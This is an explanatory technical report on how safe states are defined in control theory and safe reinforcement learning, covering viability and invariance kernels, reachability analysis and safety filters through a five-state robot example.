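# Whether a safe state can be defined without knowing the agent's future policy

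## The question and four definitions of a safe state

In control theory and in research on learning agents, a safe state is a condition of the world from which an agent will not, or need not, reach a failure that its designers want to rule out, such as a car hitting an obstacle or a robot falling down a stairwell. Designers often let an agent do its task in any way that keeps it in safe states. The idea comes from work on physical machines. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) also applies it to generative AI agents, using a monitor that checks each proposed action and a fallback that takes over when the action would lead to failure later.

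For an agent that can choose its actions, "will not fail" and "need not fail" are different conditions. A robot standing beside a drop can step back, but it can also lean out and fall. Under one definition, whether the robot is in a safe state depends on what it will do next, which is a fact about its program and not about the floor, the drop or the robot's position. Nobody can then list the safe states of an agent whose future behaviour is unknown, for instance because it is still learning. Under another definition, the state is safe if the robot is able to step back. A designer could then work out the list once, from the floor plan and the robot's body, and use it for whatever program the robot later runs. Researchers have defined safety in both of these ways and in at least two others, often under the same name.

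### Terms and a five-state example

A state is a description of the world that determines what can happen next for each action. A car's position alone is not a state, because the same braking gives different results at different speeds. Adding the car's speed brings the description much closer to a state. An action is something the agent can do in a given state, and a policy is a rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state, while other policies may also depend on what happened earlier. The failure set contains the states the agent must avoid, and the time horizon is how long it must avoid them. Most definitions of a safe state make the time horizon unlimited.

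The definitions give different answers about which states are safe, even for a robot with only five states. In Off, the robot sits in its dock without power and can only stay there. On the Floor, it can dock, which takes it to Off, or work, which takes it to the Edge of a drop. At the Edge, it can retreat to the Floor or lean out further, which takes it to Slipping. Slipping always leads to Fallen, the only failure state, which the robot can never leave. Each action has exactly one outcome. The state records where the robot is but not which program it runs.

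The robot has a choice only on the Floor and at the Edge, so it has four memoryless policies. Each policy is a pair, such as (work, retreat), that gives the action on the Floor and then the action at the Edge.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) used a similar small world, in which a hovering spaceship has five numbered states, gravity gets stronger near the ground, and state 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no thruster setting can prevent the crash, as with the robot in Slipping. In state 3 exactly one action avoids the crash, much as only retreating does at the Edge. However, the ship can never climb back from state 3, while the robot can always return from the Edge to the Floor.

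### Four definitions

Let S be the set of all states and F the failure set. Let x(t; s, π) be the state an agent reaches after t steps if it starts in s and follows policy π.

The most literal definition counts a state as safe if it is not itself a failure:

K = { s in S : s ∉ F }

For the robot, K contains Off, Floor, Edge and Slipping. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this collection the "safe set". They add that some of its states are safe only for the moment. For example, a fast car close to an obstacle has not crashed yet, but its brakes are too weak to prevent the crash. Training data can also introduce the literal definition into a system. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots whose operators stop them whenever they come close to a collision,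 so the recordings contain no failures. A learning method that treats every recorded state as safe will include states from which the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Xue and colleagues call these states "safe-yet-infeasible".

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1970s, provides two stricter definitions. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) start with a desired property of a system's future and look for two sets of starting points: those from which at least one possible future has the property, and those from which all possible futures have it. When the property is avoiding failure forever and the possible futures differ only in what the agent does, the first set is the viability kernel and the second is the invariance kernel.

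Viab = { s : for some policy π, x(t; s, π) ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

Inv = { s : for every policy π, x(t; s, π) ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

The robot's viability kernel contains Off, Floor and Edge. From Edge, the robot can retreat and then dock, after which nothing can happen to it. Slipping is excluded because every action there leads to Fallen. The invariance kernel contains only Off. It excludes Floor because a robot there could work, lean, slip and fall.

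The last of the four definitions leaves all other policies aside and concerns the one that the agent follows. The policy-relative safe set of π is

Safe(π) = { s : x(t; s, π) ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

A robot that works on the Floor and retreats at the Edge alternates between them forever, so its safe set is Off, Floor and Edge. If it docks on the Floor but leans at the Edge, it is safe on the Floor, because it never reaches the Edge from there, but it will fall if it starts at the Edge. If it works and leans, only Off is safe. The remaining policy, (dock, retreat), has the same safe set as (work, retreat). Safety under shutdown fits the same formula, with a fixed fallback such as switching off in place of π.

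| Definition | Off | Floor | Edge | Slipping | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet failed, K | safe | safe | safe | safe | – |
| Viability kernel, Viab | safe | safe | safe | – | – |
| Safe set of (work, retreat) | safe | safe | safe | – | – |
| Safe set of (dock, lean) | safe | safe | – | – | – |
| Safe set of (work, lean) | safe | – | – | – | – |
| Invariance kernel, Inv | safe | – | – | – | – |

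Off is safe under every definition and Fallen under none, so the definitions differ only on the three states in between. The robot beside the drop is safe if "safe" means that it has not fallen or that it can avoid falling, but unsafe if "safe" means that it cannot fall whatever it does. If "safe" means that the robot will not fall under its own policy, the answer depends on whether that policy retreats or leans.

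Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, complain that earlier work on safe learning uses inconsistent terms, and the complaint seems fair. Yu and colleagues use "safe set" for K, while Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe the viability kernel as the largest safe set. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, some papers use "safe set" for what this report calls the policy-relative set, which the survey itself calls "feasible". The viability kernel is also called the "largest feasible set", the "maximum feasible region" and, in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), "the largest safe controlled invariant set". Roboticists call a state like Slipping an "inevitable collision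 state", which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses for a state from which every path the aircraft can fly, however long, passes through a forbidden state.

The time horizon matters too, because a short one hides the differences between the definitions. If the only requirement is that the robot is not Fallen at this instant, all four definitions pick out the same four states. With a horizon of one step, Slipping leaves both kernels and every policy's safe set. With two steps, the Edge leaves the invariance kernel, since leaning and then slipping takes two steps, and with three steps the Floor leaves it as well. Longer horizons change nothing further. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines a finite-horizon invariance kernel as the starting states that remain inside a set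 up to some fixed time whatever a disturbance does. The unpredictable input there comes from outside, whereas here it is the robot's own choice, but the logic is the same. If the robot is tested for two steps from the Floor and does not fall under any policy, the test shows that the Floor is safe for two steps, but not that it is safe over an unlimited horizon.

### How the sets fit together

For any policy π the sets nest:

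Inv ⊆ Safe(π) ⊆ Viab ⊆ K

If every policy avoids failure from a state, then π does, and if π does, then some policy does. If some policy avoids failure at every step, it avoids it at step zero, so the state is not itself a failure. Under the policy (dock, lean), all three inclusions are strict, and the four sets contain one, two, three and four states, respectively. For worlds with finitely many states and no chance, *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) states the middle inclusion as an immediate consequence of the definitions.

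Yu and colleagues express the relation between the policy's set and the viability kernel in numbers. They take a function h that is positive in the failure set and zero or negative elsewhere, and define the safety value of a policy as the worst value of h that the agent will ever meet:

V(s, π) = the maximum of h(x(t; s, π)) over all t ≥ 0

A state belongs to Safe(π) exactly when V(s, π) is at most zero. It belongs to the viability kernel exactly when the minimum of V(s, π) over all policies is at most zero. Replacing that minimum with a maximum gives the invariance kernel. With h equal to 1 at Fallen and −1 everywhere else, the Edge has a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1, and which one applies depends on the robot's program. On the Slipping row both numbers are 1, and in Off both are −1. *Viability, Invariance and Reachability for Controlled Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2010),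 a work on gene networks, tests for invariance with a similar maximum. It takes the largest expected distance from the set, discounted over time, that any admissible control could produce, and the set is invariant exactly when this is zero from every starting point inside it.

The kernels also follow directly from the policy-relative sets:

Viab = the union of Safe(π) over all policies π

Inv = the intersection of Safe(π) over all policies π

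This does little more than restate the definitions, since "for some policy" describes a union and "for every policy" an intersection. In the example, the union is Off, Floor and Edge, and the intersection is Off. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) builds the kernel from slightly different sets. It takes the union of all viability domains, which are sets that the system can stay inside forever under suitable control. The robot has four nonempty viability domains: Off alone, Off with Floor, Floor with Edge, and all three together. Floor with Edge is a viability domain because the robot can move back and forth between them, but it is not the safe set of any policy, since Off is safe under every policy.

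A union over policies could in principle be too large for any single policy to cover. Suppose the room had a second drop, and one program leaned only at the left-hand edge while another leaned only at the right-hand edge. Each program would be safe at one edge but not the other, while the union would include both edges. Some other policy might still be safe everywhere that safety is possible. In the five-state example, the table shows that (work, retreat) is such a policy, because it covers the whole viability kernel.

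The same holds in any finite world where each action has only one possible outcome. From any state in the viability kernel, some policy avoids failure forever. Its first action must lead to a state from which failure is still avoidable, so the agent stays inside the kernel. An action that is certain to keep the agent in the kernel is a viable action. At the Edge the only viable action is retreat, while on the Floor both dock and work are viable. Choosing one viable action for each state in the kernel gives a memoryless policy, and an agent that follows it from any of those states never leaves the kernel. The chosen actions may come from different plans, and an agent that switches plans at every step might cycle through the same states forever. That would be a problem if the agent had to reach a goal, but not if it only has to avoid failure.

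Computer scientists know this as a fact about safety games, in which one player tries to keep a token inside a set of positions and the other tries to drive it out. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) cites the result that each player has a single memoryless strategy that wins from every position where that player can win. If the defender makes every move, the result implies that one policy attains the viability kernel. If the attacker makes every move, one policy attains the invariance kernel by failing from every state where failure is possible, as the policy (work, lean) does in the example.

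Massiani and colleagues call a controller (their word for a memoryless policy) "safe for the point" x if it avoids failure from x, and safe without qualification only if it avoids failure from every point of the viability kernel. By that standard, (dock, lean) is safe for the Floor but is not a safe controller. It never fails if the robot always starts on the Floor and nobody moves it.

Once the policy is fixed, the definitions based on "some" and "every" pick out the same states. Aubin and colleagues note that their two sets coincide when the system is deterministic, by which they mean that each starting point has a single possible future. *The method of characteristics revisited* states the same result for differential equations with a unique solution from each starting point. The robot's world is not deterministic in this sense, because the robot can choose, but it becomes deterministic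 when the policy is fixed as (dock, lean). The viability kernel, the invariance kernel and the policy-relative safe set then all consist of Off and Floor. The definitions therefore classify the robot beside the drop differently only while its policy remains open.

### Three meanings of "independent of the policy"

Several authors say that safety, suitably defined, does not depend on the policy. Xue and colleagues call the computation of the largest feasible set "policy-independent", and the 2024 tutorial by Yang and colleagues describes state-level feasibility as "independent of any specific policy". These claims are correct but narrower than they may sound. A definition can be independent of the policy the agent will follow and still depend on which policies are allowed and what the agent can do.

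Both kernels are independent of the policy the agent will follow. If the program (work, retreat) is replaced by (work, lean), the viability kernel is still Off, Floor and Edge and the invariance kernel is still Off, but the policy-relative safe set shrinks from three states to one. A designer can therefore compute either kernel before there is any policy. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, did this for two simple models of a running leg: a straight leg that acts as a linear spring, and a jointed leg with a linear spring in the joint, which makes the leg's overall stiffness nonlinear. On an 800 by 800 grid, they worked out which combinations of the runner's height at the top of its flight and the angle at which it puts down its leg let it keep running, without choosing a controller or a goal.

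Both kernels depend on which policies are allowed, because "some policy" and "every policy" refer to a set that somebody has to specify. If the robot's software can never retreat, only (dock, lean) and (work, lean) remain, and the viability kernel over that class is Off and Floor. If the software can never lean, the invariance kernel grows to Off, Floor and Edge.

A rule can change the class of policies less visibly. In Yang and colleagues' tutorial, a designer imposes a constraint that covers some number of steps ahead. A state is "endlessly feasible" if the constraint can still be met at every later step, whichever policies the agent picks from those that meet it. Suppose the robot must not be Fallen now or one step from now. This constraint permits leaning at the Edge, because Slipping is not Fallen, but once the robot is Slipping it can no longer meet the constraint. Only Off is endlessly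 feasible. If the constraint covers two steps instead, it rules out leaning at the Edge, so Off, Floor and Edge all qualify. The robot's actions and their outcomes are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the longer constraint leaves the agent fewer policies to pick from.

Whether a state is safe can also depend on whether the agent has memory. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to dock before it has been to the Edge, and also forbids it to go to the Edge twice. Starting on the Floor, a robot with memory can comply by working, retreating and then docking. A memoryless robot cannot, because it takes the same action on both visits to the Floor. The Floor is therefore a safe place to start only if the class includes policies with memory, because the rule forbids histories and not states. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) gives the exact amount of memory that such rules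 can require. Two histories need separate memory states when each allows some continuation that the other rules out, and the number of memory states required is the size of the largest set of histories in which every pair differs in this way. The robot's rule requires two, one for before the visit to the Edge and one for after. If the designer adds "has been to the Edge" to the description of the state, the rule becomes an ordinary failure set and a memoryless policy is enough.

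Both kernels also depend on the agent's abilities, meaning the actions it has and what they achieve. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) writes the set of available controls as a subscript on the viability kernel. A robot whose wheels cannot reverse has no way to retreat, so the Edge is no longer in its viability kernel. New abilities can change the invariance kernel too. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall that it cannot steer round, will stop within 25 metres if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, but needs 40 metres if they slow it by only 5. The same position and speed are therefore in the viability kernel only with the better brakes.

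Two bodies can also share a kernel and still differ in how hard it is to stay in it. Heim and Spröwitz compared two legs with the same set of viable states, but the nonlinear leg had many more combinations of state and action that kept the runner from falling, which leaves a policy more room for error.

Which actions count as available to an agent is partly a modelling decision. In Xue and colleagues' example, operators stop a robot that could no longer have stopped itself. The last recorded states lie outside the robot's viability kernel if only its own actions count, but inside it if the operators' intervention also counts as an available action and always works.

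## States from which failure can still be avoided

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. It comes from the viability theory of the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, which began in 1976 as a mathematical reading of the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. Aubin represented chance by a rule that gives, for each state, a set of directions in which the system may move, and necessity by constraints that the system must satisfy at every moment. An ordinary differential equation, by comparison, gives only one direction for each state. The theory was meant for ecosystems, economies and other systems whose course is neither fixed in advance nor described by probabilities. It doesn't specify who or what selects the course, so the kernel suits an agent whose program nobody has written yet.

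### Computing the kernel by trimming

The standard method starts with every state-action pair whose state is not a failure. It then deletes each pair whose outcome lies outside the current set of states, deletes each state that has no pairs left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Heim and Spröwitz used a version of this procedure for their running legs.

The five-state robot starts with six state-action pairs: staying in Off, docking or working on the Floor, retreating or leaning at the Edge, and sliding in Slipping.

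| Pass | Pairs deleted | States deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Fallen | Off, Floor, Edge, Slipping |
| 1 | slide in Slipping | Slipping | Off, Floor, Edge |
| 2 | lean at the Edge | none | Off, Floor, Edge |
| 3 | none | none | Off, Floor, Edge |

The first pass keeps Leaning because Slipping is not a failure, but the second pass removes Leaning because Slipping is no longer in the set. The three remaining states are the viability kernel, and the four remaining pairs (stay, dock, work and retreat) are the viable actions.

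The procedure must stop in a finite world, since every pass except the last deletes at least one pair. When it stops, each remaining state has an action that leads to a state in the remaining set, so the agent can stay in the set forever. This is also the largest such set. If D is another set of non-failure states in which the agent could stay forever, every state in D has an action that leads back into D. The first pass cannot delete those actions, because all of D is still in the set, so no state in D runs out of actions. The same holds in every later pass, so the final set contains all of D.

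A designer who stops early gets a set that is too large. After k passes, the remaining states are those from which the agent can avoid failure for k steps. If the robot slid for seven steps before it fell, the designer would need seven passes to remove every sliding state. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) uses these intermediate sets to approximate the kernel from above. Any set in which the system can stay forever, such as Off and Floor, approximates the kernel from below.

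The result also depends on the starting set. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) relies on a theorem that if a computation starts with too many states marked safe, it converges to the viability kernel of that starting set. Trimming only removes states, so a designer who starts with just Off and Floor will delete working, keep docking and never add the Edge.

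Failure is certain from any state outside the kernel. Heim and colleagues prove that in a finite world, an agent in one of these doomed states fails within as many steps as there are doomed states. If it could visit a doomed state twice, it could repeat the same loop forever without failing, so the state would not be doomed.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a designer usually has to replace them with a grid. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* describes the best-known version, by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre. It divides the states, time and controls into small steps, slightly enlarges the set of possible outcomes to allow for rounding, and then trims away the states it finds unsafe. The result approaches the true kernel as the steps shrink. Sources differ on what a grid of fixed size guarantees. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*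 (2017) says that, under some technical assumptions, the computed set lies inside the true kernel, so its errors would only leave out safe states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* warns that in general the computed set may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it, and may count unsafe states as safe. A designer without a proof for the particular system should assume that the computed set may include unsafe states.

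### From a yes-or-no answer to a margin

Trimming gives a yes or no for each state. To find out how close the agent must come to failure, the designer can use a margin g, which is the earlier function h with its sign reversed, so that only failures have a negative margin. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in s. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible, and it satisfies

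V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The future margin depends on the best available action. The present margin limits the result because the agent is already in s. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

Suppose g is 3 in Off, 2 on the Floor, 1 at the Edge, 1 in Slipping and −1 in Fallen. The value of Slipping is min{1, −1} = −1, although its present margin is the same as the Edge's. The value of the Edge is min{1, max(2, −1)} = 1, because the robot can retreat to the Floor. The values of Floor and Off equal their present margins, 2 and 3.

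In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method turns a game with a yes-or-no outcome into one with a numerical outcome, which standard numerical tools can solve. The backward reachable set contains the starting states from which the system is in the failure set at exactly the end of the time horizon, while the backward reachable tube contains those from which it enters the failure set at some moment within the horizon. Safety analysis requires the tube, because a car that runs over a pedestrian and drives on is no longer in the failure set at the end. When only the agent acts, the states outside the tube are those from which it can avoid failure for the whole horizon. The method also allows for an opponent, such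 as the second of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart.

### Equations with too many solutions

The equation for V has more than one solution. For Off, the equation is V(Off) = min{3, V(Off)}, which is true for every number up to 3. A learning system that only checks whether its estimates satisfy the equation could therefore settle on a wrong answer.

In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) identified the possible wrong answers when safety is labelled 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. In their equation, a state is unsafe if it is a failure or if all its actions lead to unsafe states. One solution, which they call spurious, labels every state unsafe. Every other solution labels as safe a set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing, and which it cannot enter from outside.

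The equation has exactly three solutions for the robot. The correct one marks Off, Floor and Edge as safe, and the spurious one marks nothing. The third marks only Floor and Edge, because the robot can move between them forever and cannot reach them from Off, which it never leaves. Off alone is not a solution, because the robot can dock from the Floor and the equation would then make the Floor safe too. Castellano and colleagues call the sets "maximal", but the third solution shows that such a set can still be smaller than the viability kernel. They address this by giving the learner some states already known to be safe. For the robot, labelling just Off as safe rules out both wrong solutions.

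These mistakes all fall on the cautious side. If an estimate satisfies the equation exactly in a finite world without chance, the agent can always choose an action that does not lower the estimate. Since the estimate never exceeds the current margin, the agent can keep its margin at least as large as the initial estimate. In tasks that require reaching a goal, estimates that are too high can also satisfy the equation. In an example from *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026), one action leaves the agent where it is, while another reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The correct value of staying put is one half, but any higher value also satisfies the equation, so the agent may wait forever.

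Most learning methods avoid the problem with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of the future:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

This update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. However, the update also gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose the robot slides for k steps with a margin of 1 before it falls to −1. The discounted value at the start of the slide is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive once k reaches 7, so a robot seven steps from an unavoidable fall appears safe. With γ = 0.99, it is positive once k reaches 69.

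Two papers from 2026 try to keep a single solution without this distortion. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the time horizon into slices and solves them backwards from the end. Within each slice, their small-step approximation of the equation makes the update a contraction without a discount, and they prove that the result approaches the true value as the steps shrink. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) keeps a discount but defines the value so that it still distinguishes reaching a set from not reaching it.

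### A braking car and a running leg

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. For the earlier car, with a speed of 20 metres per second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, this gives 400/16 = 25 metres. If a wet road halves the braking to 4, the car needs 50. Let d be its distance to the wall. If the margin g is simply d, the best the driver can do is brake fully at once, and for a car that can stop in time the value is

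V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

The kernel contains the combinations of distance and speed from which the car can stop before it reaches the wall. At 30 metres from the wall, the car can stop with 5 metres to spare on the dry road, but on the wet road it would need another 20 metres.

The formula does not include the driver's intentions. If the driver on the dry road intends to keep going at 20 metres per second, the car is still in the kernel at 30 metres, but it will leave the kernel a quarter of a second later, after covering the spare 5 metres. A designer can use the kernel to work out when the last chance to brake will pass, but not to predict whether the driver will brake by then.

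Heim and Spröwitz used the kernel to evaluate bodies rather than programs. They compared a linear leg with a nonlinear one, whose set of viable state-action pairs was 36 percent larger. They then removed every pair that an error in the landing angle could turn into an eventual fall. With errors of up to 5 degrees, both legs could still recover from the same range of states. Beyond 10.75 degrees, no state was safe for the linear leg, while the nonlinear leg still had safe states until 20 degrees. They then tuned the springs of a simulated one-legged robot by the same standard. Its viable states hardly changed, but the share of state-action pairs that were viable rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

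Heim and colleagues turned the idea into a safety measure for each state, which is the number of viable actions there or, when actions vary continuously, the size of the viable range. The five-state robot has a measure of 2 on the Floor, 1 in Off and at the Edge, and 0 in Slipping. The robot has only one action in Off, while at the Edge it also has a fatal one. The measure therefore shows how much choice is left but doesn't show how likely a mistake is.

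An agent can learn the measure by trial, without a model of its body. In simulations, about 8 percent of trials ended in failure, over 250 samples for a spaceship and 500 for a running leg. The method does not guarantee safety until the learning has converged, so Heim and colleagues recommend it for machines whose failures are costly but not critical.

### Many dimensions

A grid with 800 points per dimension has 640,000 points in two dimensions and about 410 billion in four. Bansal and colleagues describe this exponential growth as the main obstacle to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Heim and Spröwitz settled for 160,000 points for their one-legged robot, whose states and actions together have four dimensions.

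Recent work replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested such a method on problems with up to 80 dimensions. The 80-dimensional system splits into small parts, so they could compare the estimate with an exact solution, and the false-positive rate was 2.1 percent. A system whose parts all affect one another may be harder. They also trained a neural network for racing cars on overhead images of more than 16,000 pixels. Under a poorly tuned driving program, the simulated cars had collision rates of 56 percent on familiar tracks and 48 percent on new ones. With the network's estimate used to correct the program, they had no collisions in 50 trials.

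When the kernel is only estimated, the states inside it are not guaranteed to be safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that the usual training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may label unsafe states safe about as often as it labels safe states unsafe. In a six-dimensional problem with two aircraft, an earlier method called DeepReach overestimated the safety value at about half of the states. ConDR, which trains the network to err on the low side, overestimated it at fewer than 1 percent. Even from states that an exact computation had shown to be safe, aircraft facing a pursuer trained to catch them collided in 7.8 percent of runs with ConDR, compared with 9.8 percent with DeepReach and 16 percent with no protection.

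Labelling every state unsafe does not help either. When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training that prevents this, the network took control all the time but had not learned a useful direction to steer. In a smaller version of the aircraft problem, the aircraft collided in 35 percent of runs, about twice the rate with no protection.

Some of the progress in high dimensions has been in estimating the safe set of a single fixed policy, not the viability kernel. For example, in *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) learned safety values for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, but only under one walking policy that they had already trained.

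### Wrong models and wrong failure sets

Suppose a designer computes the kernel for brakes that achieve 8 metres per second squared, but the road allows only 4. At 20 metres per second, the kernel then wrongly marks every distance from 25 to just under 50 metres as safe. A car that begins to brake at 25 metres will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

A safety margin can cover such errors up to a known size. Givens and colleagues trained networks with several margins, then made the pursuing aircraft faster and the fleeing one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the speed error was about as large as the margin, then rose. Larger margins also made the estimated unsafe region less accurate, so a designer has to judge in advance how wrong the model might be.

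The kernel can also be computed correctly from the wrong failure set. If the robot has to stay switched on to listen for a fire alarm, Off belongs in the failure set. The kernel is then Floor and Edge, and docking, which seemed safest, is no longer viable. If instead the robot might knock tools onto people below when it stands at the Edge, then Edge belongs in the failure set, the kernel is Off and Floor, and working is not viable. The robot's body and the building are the same in each case. Trimming cannot detect that a state is missing from the failure set, because that set is one of its inputs.

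Some failures, such as a spill, are hard to define by position and speed, so researchers now learn the failure set as well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal description and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier marks some of these descriptions as failures, and the reachability computation runs inside the model. Errors in the world model or the classifier become errors in the kernel. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses failure sets that change after training. Users can show the system an image of what it must avoid, and the system adapts its safety estimate to that image.

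### States that look alike

A single memoryless policy can cover the whole kernel of a finite world without chance, but only if the agent can tell its states apart. Suppose the robot in the room with two drops can step left or right at either edge. At the left-hand edge, stepping right takes it back to the Floor and stepping left makes it slip. At the right-hand edge, the effects are reversed. Both edges are in the viability kernel, since each has an action that saves the robot.

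Now suppose the room is dark and the two edges look the same to the robot's camera. Each state is still viable, but no single policy open to the robot keeps it safe at both edges, because a policy that relies on the camera must take the same action at both. Stepping right is safe at the left-hand edge but makes the robot fall at the other, and stepping left does the opposite. Choosing at random gives an even chance of falling at each. Memory helps only if something earlier revealed which edge the robot was approaching, because the first wrong step is fatal.

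A designer can repair the definition by applying it to the information the robot has. Each state is then the set of positions consistent with everything the robot has sensed and done. The set containing both edges has no viable action, so trimming deletes it. If working on the Floor can lead to that set, trimming also deletes working as an option and leaves only docking. The resulting kernel depends on the robot's sensors as well as its body, but still not on its program.

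This repair requires the designer to know what the sensors might miss. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied robots whose world model had never represented the missing quantity. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With an ordinary camera, the learned safety system failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it always succeeded. The robot failed because its internal description hardly distinguished a hot pan from a cooler one. It did not face the dilemma of the two edges, since lifting the pan early would have been safe at any temperature.

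In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made that mistake for only one movement. Kim and colleagues found that extra sensors could help even if the robot had them only during training, although the robot then behaved more cautiously.

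## Filters that keep any policy inside the safe set

A robot in the viability kernel can avoid failure, but its policy may still make it fall. A safety filter, or shield, prevents this by checking each of the policy's actions before the robot carries it out. The filter allows viable actions, which keep the robot in the kernel, and replaces any other action with a viable one.

We can prove by induction that the filter works. Suppose the agent starts in the kernel. Every state there has at least one viable action, so the filter always has one to pass on, and that action leads to a state in the kernel. The agent therefore never leaves the kernel and, since the kernel contains no failures, never fails. The proof requires no assumptions about the policy, which may use memory, choose at random, change after every step or be designed to cause failure.

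For the five-state robot, the filter only has to replace leaning with retreating at the Edge.

| Policy | What the robot does with the filter | Safe set without the filter | Safe set with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dock, retreat) | dock, retreat | Off, Floor, Edge | Off, Floor, Edge |
| (work, retreat) | work, retreat | Off, Floor, Edge | Off, Floor, Edge |
| (dock, lean) | dock, retreat | Off, Floor | Off, Floor, Edge |
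| (work, lean) | work, retreat | Off | Off, Floor, Edge |

The filter enlarges the invariance kernel, the set of states that are safe under every policy, from Off alone to Off, Floor and Edge, which is the robot's original viability kernel. The invariance kernel under the filter always equals the original viability kernel. The induction shows that every state in the viability kernel is safe under every filtered policy. No state outside it is safe, because failure there is certain whatever the agent does, and the filter can only choose among the agent's own actions.

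### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The designer supplies a safety rule in a formal language and a coarse model of the environment (an abstraction). An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks the next action. It computes the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to such states.

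One example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the model, and the designer never specified it directly.

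A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the shield replaces choices, the designer has to decide whether the agent learns from a penalty for the action it proposed or from the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may propose unsafe actions either way, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In their simulated driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed.

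The shield also provably interferes as little as the model permits. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did next. A vague model therefore reduces the agent's freedom but not its safety, as long as the model includes everything the real environment can do.

### Learning with a perfect filter

Engineers have often assumed that a filter makes an agent worse at its task, since it blocks some of what the agent tries. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that it need not. They define a safety-critical decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to a strict condition:

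maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for every t ] = 1

Chance may affect how well the task goes, but the probability of failure must be zero. An action therefore counts as viable only if all its possible outcomes lie in the kernel. A perfect filter φ takes a state s in the kernel and a proposed action a, and satisfies two conditions:

1. φ(s, a) is viable for every action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already viable.

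The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second prevents it from interfering needlessly. Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, so proposing action a in state s has the same consequences and reward as taking φ(s, a).

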